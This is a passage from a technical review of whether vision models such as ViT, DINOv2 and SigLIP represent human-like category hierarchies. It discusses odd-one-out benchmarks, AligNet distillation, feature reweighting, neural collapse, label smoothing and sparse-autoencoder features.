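| ViT-S | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| People (noise ceiling) | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The published article reports a coarse range of 36.1% to 57.4% and, excluding DINOv1, a fine range of 46.0% to 57.7%. Both ranges also exclude ViT-L, which scored lower. ViT-B and ViT-L did barely better than chance on coarse triplets, although they separated individual classes about as well as people did.

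Dot products could explain part of the mismatch, but not all of it. They grow with the length of the vectors, so if three pictures are about equally similar in direction, the one with the shortest vector becomes the odd one out, whatever it shows. Muttenthaler and colleagues also used a measure of network similarity that ignores vector length, and compared it with another dataset in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. The rank correlation was still only 0.06 for ViT-B and 0.04 for ViT-L, against 0.49 for DINOv2.

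Inception v3, a later version of the classifier behind the map of dogs and primates, scored 36.1% on coarse triplets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that such classifiers group animals together, because many coarse triplets don't contain two animals and the task compares single photographs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found agreement with WordNet in averages over many photographs, using activations from throughout the network. A weak tendency can be clear in averages but outweighed by color or background in a single comparison.

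#### Is local structure really captured?

In their introduction, Muttenthaler and colleagues write that networks "successfully encode the local human-perceived similarity structure" among close relatives such as dog breeds, but are weaker on broad relations. Their fine-grained scores are weaker than this suggests, since only DINOv1 came near the ceiling and ViT-L was 25 points below it.

The statement is better supported as a comparison. All seven networks scored higher on fine-grained triplets than on coarse ones. Agreement between people was also 4 points higher on the fine-grained triplets, but after allowing for that, every network except DINOv2 was still closer to the human level on those triplets than on the coarse ones. The difference was small for ViT-L and CapPa.

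"Local" could also refer to the class-boundary triplets, where five of the seven networks scored about as well as people or better. This is unsurprising for the three classifiers, which were trained to sort ImageNet photographs into ImageNet classes. The DINO networks are better evidence because they reached about 90% without training on labels.

It is also doubtful whether the fine-grained triplets test relations between breeds. According to the description of the sampling, all three pictures come from one randomly chosen ImageNet class, so a dog triplet might show three Samoyeds. People would then be judging differences in pose, age or setting, and a network could fail at this but still arrange the breeds well. *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the data, gives different dog breeds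 as an example of a fine-grained triplet. If the later description is right, Levels doesn't test what this reference calls fine structure, and the statement about dog breeds needs other evidence.

### Lizards among the plants

Muttenthaler and colleagues use lizards as an example of the problem. In ViT-B's feature space, lizards lie near some plants and fruits because the pictures share textures, colors or backgrounds. ViT-B can still distinguish a lizard from a fern when it classifies them, but its distances don't group lizards with the other animals.

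The same sensitivity to appearance could put dogs near monkeys, which would look like a taxonomy, but it could also put lizards near leaves. A test for an animal category should therefore include reptiles, fish and insects as well as furry mammals.

### AligNet

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to correct the distances. Training a network directly on THINGS works badly because the network overfits to the 1,854 pictures. In nearly all their attempts, the network became worse at learning ImageNet classes from a single example. They therefore used human judgments to adjust one network, then used that network to produce a much larger dataset of judgments, called AligNet, for training others.

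The adjusted network, called the teacher, is a large version of SigLIP. They kept its weights fixed and fitted a linear transformation of its activation vectors, $x'=Wx+b$. For each triplet, they turned the dot products $S$ of the transformed vectors into probabilities:

$$q_{ab}=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

$i$, $j$ and $k$ are the three pictures, and $q_{ab}$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ are the most similar pair. The fitting brought these probabilities close to estimates of how people's answers would divide, so that the teacher's uncertainty would match people's.

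Matching people's choices as closely as possible can damage relations that the task never tests. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), a forerunner of this method, therefore added a penalty to preserve the local structure of the original space. AligNet's penalty is

$$\lambda\|W-\bar w I\|_F^2$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the numbers on the diagonal of $W$, $I$ is the identity matrix and the subscript $F$ means that the squares of all the entries are added up. If $W$ were exactly $\bar w I$, it would stretch every coordinate by the same factor and leave each point's neighbors unchanged. The penalty keeps $W$ near that case. After fitting, the teacher's score on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

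Next, they ran ImageNet's training photographs through the teacher and divided them into 500 clusters, without using the labels. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet as a soft label. For example, if the dot products are 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish and 0 for cat and starfish, the probability of being the odd one out is 67% for the starfish, 24% for the cat and 9% for the fox. A bare choice would identify only the starfish, without showing that the cat was the next most likely choice.

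The last step is distillation, training one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The researchers trained each of the other networks as a student until its three probabilities came close to the teacher's. All the student's weights could change, but training penalized large changes from their original values.

#### How the distances changed

After this training, all seven students scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on coarse triplets, above the noise ceiling. Their fine-grained scores rose, except for DINOv1's, which stayed the same. All seven fine-grained scores were between 58.9% and 62.9%, still below the ceiling. Class-boundary scores rose to between 93.1% and 94.2%.

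The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) reports a relative improvement of up to 93.5%. ViT-L improved by that much, rising from 35.5%, which is close to chance, to 68.6%. DINOv2 reached the same level from 57.4%, a relative improvement of only 19.5%.

Some of the improvement came from copying a stronger network rather than from human judgments. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues distilled the same teacher without first fitting it to THINGS. This raised ViT-B's coarse score from 36.1% to 56.2%, about 20 of the 32 points gained with the full method, which reached 67.7%. For DINOv2, the same control lowered the score from 57.4% to 49.4%.

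The control also helps explain how the distances changed. The table gives the average change for pairs of photographs in ViT-B, in standard deviations, where a negative number means that they moved closer together relative to other pairs:

| Relation | Example | Teacher fitted to people | Teacher not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| same narrow category | two golden retrievers | −1.73 | +1.78 |
| same everyday category | poodle and golden retriever | −1.51 | +1.45 |
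| same broad category | owl and poodle | −0.75 | −0.83 |
| different broad categories | owl and truck | +0.40 | −0.10 |

With the teacher fitted to human judgments, the changes followed the hierarchy at every level. With the control teacher, animals moved closer to other kinds of animal, but pictures of the same kind of dog moved apart. So human judgments had their largest effect at the narrowest level, even though THINGS has only one picture of each object. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the control teacher relied more on superficial differences, such as whether a photograph is in color.

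As a test of this explanation, 49 people rated the similarity of 200 pairs of photographs on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Both photographs in each pair came from the same class. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the similarities in the version trained on human judgments and −0.12 with those in the control. But the raters had been told to ignore superficial visual features, which would favor the version trained on human judgments if the explanation is right. The result therefore supports the explanation more than it shows which version matches people's unprompted judgments.

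#### One-shot learning, new subgroups and difficult photographs

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the new arrangement made the networks more useful. They tested one-shot learning by training a simple classifier on each network's activation vectors, with one labeled picture per class. AligNet improved results in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. For DINOv2, accuracy on a dataset of cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold.

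Muttenthaler and colleagues' control showed that most of the one-shot gains came from the teacher and the distillation. Fitting the teacher to human judgments gave a small further advantage in 80 of 110 combinations. The one-shot results are therefore weak evidence that a missing hierarchy limited the original networks' performance.

Tests of distribution shift, in which the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures, are more relevant. The BREEDS benchmarks train a classifier on some members of a group and test it on others. For example, it might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles. This requires the members of a group to have something in common in the feature space. AligNet improved every network on all four benchmarks. Even the teacher improved after training on its own AligNet judgments, a gain that can't come from copying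 a stronger network.

A network trained from random weights on AligNet alone also did about as well as the others on two of the four benchmarks. But on one-shot learning of ImageNet classes, it reached only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. A network thus seems to learn broad groups well from AligNet, but not all the details that distinguish one class from another.

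Results on robustness were mixed. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. On blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings and sculptures, the average gain was under 2 points, and SigLIP became slightly worse.

The gains on BREEDS suggest that the original distances represented broad groups poorly, and that correcting this is useful. They can't show whether the original networks contained the groups in some weaker form, because distillation changed all the networks' weights. Testing that requires a method that keeps the weights fixed and changes only how the features count toward distance.

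### Reweighting the features

In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016) asked people to rate the similarity of every pair among 120 animal photographs from 0 to 10, collecting ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs. They compared each pair's average rating with the dot product of the two photographs' feature vectors from the last hidden layer of VGG, an ImageNet classifier.

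The dot products explained 43% of the variation in people's ratings. Older image features that measure edges and local patterns explained less than 1%. On a map of the network's similarities, zebras lay next to other zebras. But when Peterson and colleagues clustered these similarities, much of the structure in the human ratings was missing. The human ratings formed nine recognizable groups of animals within several major divisions.

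They then gave each of the layer's 4,096 features a weight:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_k w_k f_{ik}f_{jk}$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for picture $i$. With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary dot product. They chose the weights that best predicted the ratings, with a penalty on large weights, and tested them on held-out pairs. The weighted similarities explained 84% of the variation, and the major groups of animals reappeared in the clusters.

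For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, one for greenness and one for animal body parts. A lizard on a leaf is (4, 1), a fern is (4, 0) and a dog is (0, 2). The dot product is 16 for the lizard and the fern but only 2 for the lizard and the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. With a weight of 0.1 on greenness and 4 on body parts, the products become 1.6 and 8, and the fern is the odd one out. The vectors didn't change. They already contained the information that lizards are animals, but greenness outweighed it in the first comparison.

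#### How far the result generalizes

A model with thousands of adjustable weights could fit well by chance, but when Peterson and colleagues shuffled the features, the fitted weights explained less than 1% of the variation. A larger study, *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017), added a stricter test in which no picture appeared in both the training pairs and the test pairs. For animals, the variation explained fell from 84% to 74%. Unweighted features explained 58% in this study, perhaps because the researchers had first put all the features on the same scale. The reliability of the human ratings was 0.90.

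The weights did not transfer well between subjects. Those fitted to animals explained 11% of the variation for fruits, where unweighted features explained 27%. Weights fitted to automobiles explained 36% for animals, also less than unweighted features did. Fitting one set of weights to six subjects together worked better, raising the overall figure from 30% to 60%. So different comparisons need different features, and those that bring out the groups of animals are not a general scale of meaning that the network underweights.

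Peterson and colleagues also applied the animal weights to 120 new animal pictures and sorted these into three clusters. Primates were grouped with four-legged animals without the weights but became more distinct with them, as in people's judgments. This is only one example, and the first animal set contained no dogs, but it bears on the original observation because it shows that the closeness between primates and other mammals in VGG was partly a departure from human judgment. Experiments with other participants supported the weights more generally, as people learned to sort pictures into clusters more easily when the clusters were based on weighted rather than unweighted similarities.

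In the first study, when Peterson and colleagues used the reweighted features to classify 19 kinds of animal, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Features that set one species apart help identify it but tend to obscure what it shares with other species. An ordinary distance combines these distinguishing features with the shared ones.

#### Present but not dominant

"The network has a hierarchy" can therefore mean either that the ordinary distances already follow the hierarchy or that someone who knows the hierarchy can find weights that bring it out. Peterson and colleagues showed the second for animals. It is a weaker claim, because the same features might also yield groups based on color or habitat if people had rated the animals by those instead. Recovering a taxonomy shows that the features carry the necessary information, but not how much that taxonomy shaped the space.

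Some parts of a feature space match human judgments better than others. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* divided the features of 162 networks into dimensions that recur across many networks and dimensions specific to one network. The recurring half predicted people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time and the specific half 37%, where chance is 33%. The specific dimensions related more to low-level visual properties, so they may partly hide the broader groups in ordinary distances.

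Muttenthaler and colleagues provide a modern version of the reweighting test. They fitted the same kind of linear transformation that they had used for the teacher to each of the other networks, leaving the weights fixed. These are the coarse-grained scores:

| Network | Original distances | After linear transformation | After full AligNet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 68.2% | 68.5% |
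| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| ViT-S | 40.1% | 46.3% | 67.1% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 41.8% | 68.6% |

For SigLIP and CapPa, which learned from captions, the transformation did about as much as retraining the whole network, so their features must already have contained nearly all the broad structure that the task tests. For the three classifiers, the transformation recovered only 5 to 6 points out of about 30.

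That doesn't prove the classifiers lack the structure. Reweighting worked well on VGG, which is also an ImageNet classifier, but Peterson and colleagues both fitted and tested the weights on animals. The transformation for the classifiers had to carry over from THINGS to ImageNet photographs, under a penalty for disturbing each point's neighbors.

ViT-B and DINOv1 have the same architecture and both learned from ImageNet photographs, but only ViT-B used the labels. DINOv1's original distances scored 16 points higher than ViT-B's on coarse triplets and 17 points higher on fine-grained ones. The two training methods differ in other ways too, so the labels may not be the only cause.

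## Whether training on labels erases the relations between classes

The training objective may help explain why ViT-B's distances matched people's judgments of broad categories so poorly. For each photograph, a classifier turns its scores for the $C$ classes into probabilities, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss

$$-\log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The other probabilities don't appear in the formula. If the network gives a photograph of a Samoyed a 0.9 probability of being a Samoyed, the loss is 0.105 whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "husky" or to "teapot." This indifference alone wouldn't remove a resemblance the network has picked up from the pictures, but very long training seems to go further.

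### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers that already labeled virtually every training picture correctly. The loss can still fall then, because the probability of the correct label can rise from 0.99 to 0.999. They trained 480 networks with three kinds of architecture on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and studied the last layer before the output. As training continued, that layer's activation vectors moved toward a very regular arrangement with four properties, two of which concern distances. They named this arrangement neural collapse.

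The first is that each class shrinks toward a point. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the vector of picture $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the class mean and $\mu_G$ the mean of all the pictures. The scatter within classes and the scatter between them are

$$\Sigma_W=\underset{i,c}{\text{Ave}}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\underset{c}{\text{Ave}}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

and researchers usually follow their ratio:

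$$\text{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\,\text{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)\to 0$$

The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, which plays the part of division here.

The second property is that the centered class means, $\mu_c-\mu_G$, approach equal lengths and equal angles. For any two different classes $c$ and $c'$,

$$\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|-\|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\|\to 0,\qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\;\mu_{c'}-\mu_G)\to-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

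The value of the cosine follows from the centering. Rescale the centered means to length 1 and call them $u_c$. They add up to zero, because the centered means do and all have the same length. If every pair has the same cosine $s$, then

$$0=\Big\|\sum_c u_c\Big\|^2=C+C(C-1)s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With three classes, the cosine between any two means is −0.5, and the means form an equilateral triangle. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cosine is −1/999, or about −0.001, which is an angle of 90.06 degrees. Any two of the rescaled means are then 1.415 apart, so a Samoyed is as far from a husky as from a gorilla or a teapot. This arrangement, called a simplex, contains no hierarchy.

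Averages over groups of classes can hide this. In a simplex, the cosine between the centered averages of two separate groups with $m$ and $n$ classes is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{mn}{(C-m)(C-n)}}$$

If all 1,000 ImageNet classes were equally far apart, the cosine similarity, measured from the overall mean, between the mean of the 118 dog classes and the mean of the 20 primate classes would be −0.052. For dogs and the four bear classes, it would be −0.023. Bears would seem closer to dogs than primates do, as in the correct taxonomy, but only because ImageNet has fewer bear classes than primate classes. Averaging the distances over all pairs with one class from each group avoids this error.

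### Proofs that leave out the pictures

Most proofs of neural collapse rely on the unconstrained features model. It removes everything below the last layer and treats each picture's activation vector $h_i$ as a free choice, to be optimized together with the output weights $W$ and offsets $b$. In a common form, the problem is

$$\min_{W,b,H}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(Wh_i+b,\,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|W\|_F^2+\|H\|_F^2+\|b\|^2\right)$$

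where $H$ collects all the vectors $h_i$, $y_i$ is the label of picture $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and the last term keeps the numbers small.

This problem doesn't include the pictures themselves. If every class has the same number of pictures, swapping the names "husky" and "teapot" changes nothing, so there is no reason within the problem to put Samoyeds nearer to either. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reviews a series of proofs that the best solutions space the classes equally, which the symmetry alone doesn't prove.

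The usual justification for the model is that a deep network is flexible enough to produce almost any vectors for its training pictures. Even if it is, training may not produce those vectors in a limited time. A real network processes Samoyeds and huskies with the same weights, so a change to the weights that moves one breed's vectors tends to move the other's.

*Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) took the data into account and proved the first property, that each class shrinks to a point, for a three-layer network. This doesn't settle whether the relations between classes disappear, since the points could still be arranged hierarchically.

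According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), collapse also requires labels without noise and training that continues past zero error toward zero loss. The layer must also be wide enough, because $C$ equally spaced points need $C-1$ dimensions. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 dimensions and ViT-B's has 768, so neither can space 1,000 class means exactly equally.

### Classes hidden under a shared label

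Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the pictures still matter once a network has collapsed. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, pairing airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels alone. Measures of both properties fell, as the theory predicts. If the collapse had been complete, airplanes and dogs would have ended up at the same point.

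Within each merged class, pictures from the same original class remained closer to each other than to pictures from the other original class, even after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Yang and colleagues used t-SNE and a clustering algorithm to split each merged class in two, then trained a linear classifier on the original activation vectors with these clusters as labels. The classifier sorted over 93% of the test pictures into the correct one of the ten original classes, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Yang and colleagues had to specify the number of clusters and pick the best match between clusters and class names, but neither step could produce such a score if the classes had merged in the activations.

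The ten original classes appeared in the distances early in training, and the five merged classes appeared later.

The experiment shows that distinctions between classes persist under a shared label. Airplanes and dogs are an arbitrary pair, so it doesn't show that related classes stay close under different labels, which is what hierarchy would require. The theorem in the same paper has a similar limit. The theorem is that in a network with one hidden layer and four clusters of data, two clusters with the same label remain separate. But it assumes that the cluster centers are at right angles to one another, so no cluster is more closely related to one of the others than to the rest.

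In one of two more relevant experiments, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two, so that half the dogs had one label and half had another. The two halves of a class started out close together, and at the end of training they were still closer than other pairs of labels, though less clearly. The relation between the halves therefore survived training on labels that separated them. But the two halves contain the same kind of picture, while pictures of dogs and monkeys have much less in common.

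In the other test, they used the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, such as "aquatic mammals," as training labels. On t-SNE plots, crabs mixed with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, while buses, trains and pickup trucks stood apart from the bicycles. Classes in randomly assembled groups separated much better. So a shared label merges related classes more completely than unrelated ones. But crabs and lobsters also look alike, and this test doesn't show whether they would stay close under separate labels. The results also depended on the network. ResNet and DenseNet kept the merged CIFAR-10 classes apart, but VGG did not.

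### Relations that appear early and then fade

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, gave related inputs separate labels. In their simplest experiment, small transformers took an identification number, a color such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle," and learned to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle." Red circles and red squares share a color, but their labels are as separate as those of red circles and blue stars.

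Zhao and colleagues compared the dot products between the 800 examples with two predictions of similarity, one based on the number of shared attributes and the other based only on the label. Early in training, the attribute-based prediction fit some models almost perfectly. By epoch 10,000 it fit much less well, and the label-based prediction was the better fit, especially in the larger models. The fit of the attribute-based prediction also rose and fell when they left out pairs with the same label, so the clustering of examples by label doesn't fully explain the change.

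The shared inputs probably explain the early resemblance. "Dark red" is evidence for both "red circle" and "red square," so learning about one also shifts the representation of the other. Fur and four legs could link dogs and monkeys in the same way, in which case the early hierarchy would be based at least partly on appearance.

The later loss doesn't happen in every model. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of the attribute-based arrangement in a much simpler model that adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to length 1. Without the rescaling, the arrangement remained. In an artificial language with nested phrases, narrow transformers also kept more of it than wide ones.

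They suggest that the class relations others have found in image classifiers belong to this early phase. That is plausible, but results from eight labels and 800 examples are weak evidence of how long the phase would last with 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs.

### How far real image classifiers go

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, followed networks through their training on ImageNet and found that they learned broad categories first. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its final accuracy at distinguishing animals, artifacts and everything else after 6 epochs, compared with 64 epochs for random groups of the same sizes.

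Malashin and colleagues also correlated the distances between classes with the number of links between them in WordNet. The correlation rose steeply over the first five epochs, peaked at 0.6 in the top layers around the middle of training, and then declined. This resembles what Zhao and colleagues found, but in a realistic setting. However, Malashin and colleagues measured the distances after using UMAP to reduce the vectors to ten dimensions, which could have distorted the larger distances.

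To study neural collapse, researchers trained a ResNet-152 for 350 epochs without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering the training pictures. Even then, the network moved only moderately toward collapse. The broad categories seemed to vanish from a UMAP map of individual photographs, but on a map of class centers they were fading yet still visible at the last epoch. Adding mirrored pictures to the training set prevented the collapse, and no collapse appeared on the validation photographs.

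This network classified 65% of validation photographs correctly, compared with 79% for the ResNet-50 trained in the normal way. Someone training a network for use would therefore not choose the recipe that comes closest to collapse.

Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, found that the relations between classes faded less. They trained six networks for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, and compared classes by their output weights rather than their means. Under full collapse, a class's output weights and its mean would point the same way. Agreement with WordNet rose for about 25 epochs, dipped slightly and then leveled off. At epoch 200, the table of similarities still had clear blocks for animals and artifacts. Vision transformers ended with higher agreement than convolutional networks.

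The most similar classes moved apart after an early peak in similarity, and the least similar ones moved closer together. This is a step toward equal spacing, but the networks stopped well short of it. For most of the networks, the average cosine also fell to nearly zero, which Filus and Żarski read as a drive toward right angles. That is weaker evidence, because $C$ class vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ whether or not their arrangement is hierarchical. The spread of the cosines shows whether relations between the classes remain.

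### Label smoothing

A small change to the training targets can remove much more. Label smoothing, a common technique for making classifiers less overconfident, replaces the usual targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest with

$$y_c^{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,y_c+\frac{\alpha}{C}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, a Samoyed's target is 0.9001 for "Samoyed" and 0.0001 for each other class, whether husky or teapot. The ordinary loss is indifferent to how the network divides the remaining probability, but as Guo and colleagues show, the smoothed loss is lowest when all the wrong classes get equal shares. With just three classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the losses for a photograph of a Samoyed would be:

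| Samoyed | Husky | Teapot | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.298 |

The smoothed loss thus penalizes the network for treating a Samoyed as more like a husky than like a teapot.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, showed how label smoothing changes the relations between classes in Inception-v4, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They projected the activations for toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish, onto the plane through the output weights of the three classes. The projection is linear, so it doesn't create clusters as t-SNE can. With ordinary targets, the two kinds of poodle lay close together, and some poodles lay nearer the tench than others. With smoothing, the poodles formed an arc at a constant distance from the tench, and those differences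 almost disappeared. The two kinds of poodle were still hard to tell apart, so some of their resemblance remained. Accuracy was 80.9% with and without smoothing, so the change couldn't be detected from accuracy alone.

The missing gradations also mattered for distillation. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). The two teachers also differed in the technique used against overfitting. On CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly with smoothing, and sometimes did worse.

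Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between a network's scores for two classes gave about which of 600 training pictures the network had received. The maximum possible was $\log 600$, or 6.4. Late in training, the estimate was just above $\log 2$, or 0.69, which is enough to tell the two classes apart but little more. The estimate measures the loss of differences between pictures rather than between classes, so the projections are more direct evidence about hierarchy.

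Later studies support the main finding. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) found that the class centers in FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, were equally far apart with label smoothing but not with ordinary targets. Guo and colleagues trained networks for 800 epochs and found that smoothing produced faster and stronger neural collapse than ordinary training. When the classes were equally compact under both methods, smoothing also brought them closer to equal spacing.

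*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the projections but presented the result more favorably, because similar classes moved farther apart and became easier to distinguish. This separation helps classification but is a problem for anyone looking for a hierarchy. Two networks with the same architecture, data and accuracy can differ greatly in how they relate dogs to primates, so a study of class distances should state which targets the network was trained on.

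### Other layers and other objectives

Relations missing from the last layer may still exist in lower layers. Zhao and colleagues found that labels generally had the strongest influence near the output, while shared attributes could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. However, *From Coefficients to Directions* (2025) cites evidence that equal spacing can build up gradually through the middle layers. And in the ImageNet measurements of Malashin and colleagues, lower layers agreed with WordNet's hierarchy less than the top layers did throughout training.

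Partial collapse could also explain the odd-one-out scores of the large classifier ViT-L. In a fully collapsed space, three pictures from different classes would be equally similar, as would three from the same class, so the network would match people's choices only at the chance rate of 33%. It would have no trouble when just one picture came from another class. ViT-L fits this pattern fairly well. It was close to chance when all three pictures came from different classes, only a little better when they shared a class, and accurate when just one came from another class. Retraining all its weights also restored far more of the broad structure than a linear transformation did, as one would expect if the last layer had lost relations that could still be recovered from earlier layers. Measuring the spread of ViT-L's class cosines would be a more direct test.

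DINOv2 learned without labels, so it had no set of classes to push apart, and it did much better on the first kind of triplet. Training on captions, which vary in how general they are, is an intermediate case.

Language models also learn by classification, since they predict the next token from a fixed list, but they often can't space their classes equally. Müller and colleagues note that a translation model with about 30,000 tokens and 512 dimensions has far too few dimensions for a simplex. Next-token targets can also preserve relations between classes. If sentences about dogs and sentences about monkeys often continue with the same words, training a model to predict those words draws the sentences' activation vectors together. Zhao and colleagues point out that this effect weakens in long texts, where almost every context is unique and has only one continuation.

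*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) measured how far 14 language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, were from collapse. In all but one, differences between contexts of the same token made up 79% to 91% of the variation in activations. Differences between tokens of the same category accounted for another 4% to 13%, and differences between broad categories for only a small share, which hardly changed with model size. These models don't shrink each token to a point. The differences between broad categories could still form a well-ordered hierarchy, since their share of the variation doesn't show how the categories are arranged.

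## Single learned features that stand for whole groups of animals

A hierarchy could appear in single learned features as well as in distances between classes. For example, a network could represent whales with one feature that is active for every kind of whale. Researchers can search for such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned features.

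Researchers can examine what a feature responds to or where its decoder direction lies. A feature that is active only for orcas and grey whales stands for whales, whether its direction lies nearer to that of a hippopotamus feature or a shark feature. The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found features in CLIP and similar models that were active almost only for text or only for images, although the features' directions barely separated text from images. Their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) kept only the strongest features for each input, so a slight difference in direction could decide whether a feature was active.

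### Features that respond to whole groups

Olson and colleagues trained 40 SAEs on ImageNet photographs, one for each layer of DINOv2. Each SAE received the class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image across the layers. The researchers then compared the classes that activated each feature with the groups in WordNet.

Let $C_k$ be the set of classes for which feature $k$ is active. The lowest common hypernym, $h_k$, is the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. Its height is the average number of links from those classes up to it:

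$$\text{height}(C_k)=\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{\omega\in C_k}\text{dist}(\omega,h_k)$$

Ontological coverage is the share of the category's classes for which the feature is active:

$$\text{coverage}(C_k)=\frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

where $L(h_k)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes under $h_k$. ImageNet's four bear classes and its giant panda show how the two measures behave:

| Classes that activate the feature | Lowest common hypernym | Height | Coverage |
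|---|---|---|---|
| brown bear | brown bear | 0 | 1 |
| three of the four bears | bear | 1 | 0.75 |
| all four bears | bear | 1 | 1 |
| all four bears and the giant panda | carnivore | 2 | 0.03 |

The score in the last row is low because WordNet lists the giant panda with raccoons, so the narrowest shared category has nearly 160 classes. The giant panda is a bear by descent, so a feature that recognized the biological bear family perfectly would score 0.03. A feature active for only one class always scores 1, as does a feature active for all 1,000. Olson and colleagues therefore consider coverage and height together. They don't specify how strongly or how often a feature must be active for a class to count.

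In the early layers, the class token contained almost no usable information. Linear classifiers trained on it couldn't identify the classes, and few SAE features were active. At layer 24, most features were active either for one class or for many dissimilar ones. One exception was active only for seven species of bird. Its coverage, the fraction of classes in the shared category that activate it, was 0.119. This implies a category of 59 classes, which is the number of birds in ImageNet.

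Ninety features that were active for more than one class had full coverage by layer 36. The groups they stood for included whales, sharks together with rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

Chance can't explain that number. In a tree, groups of two classes can't overlap, so 1,000 classes contain at most 500 such groups, out of 499,500 possible pairs. Even if each of the 12,288 features at layer 36 were active for a random pair of classes, only about 12 would match a whole group.

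*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) later added comparisons across all 40 layers. Coverage was above 0.99 for 479 of 491,520 SAE features, 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the 61,440 original coordinates. SAEs are clearly better at finding such groups, but only about one feature in a thousand exceeded this threshold. It is unclear whether the 479 include features for single classes, which would not be evidence of a hierarchy.

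With full coverage, the whale feature is active for both of ImageNet's whale classes and for no shark, while the feature for sharks and rays is active for no whale. DINOv2 therefore learned, without labels, to distinguish the two groups despite their similar bodies and the blue water around them. Olson and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that activate the whale feature, and describe them as focusing on meaningful parts of the photographs.

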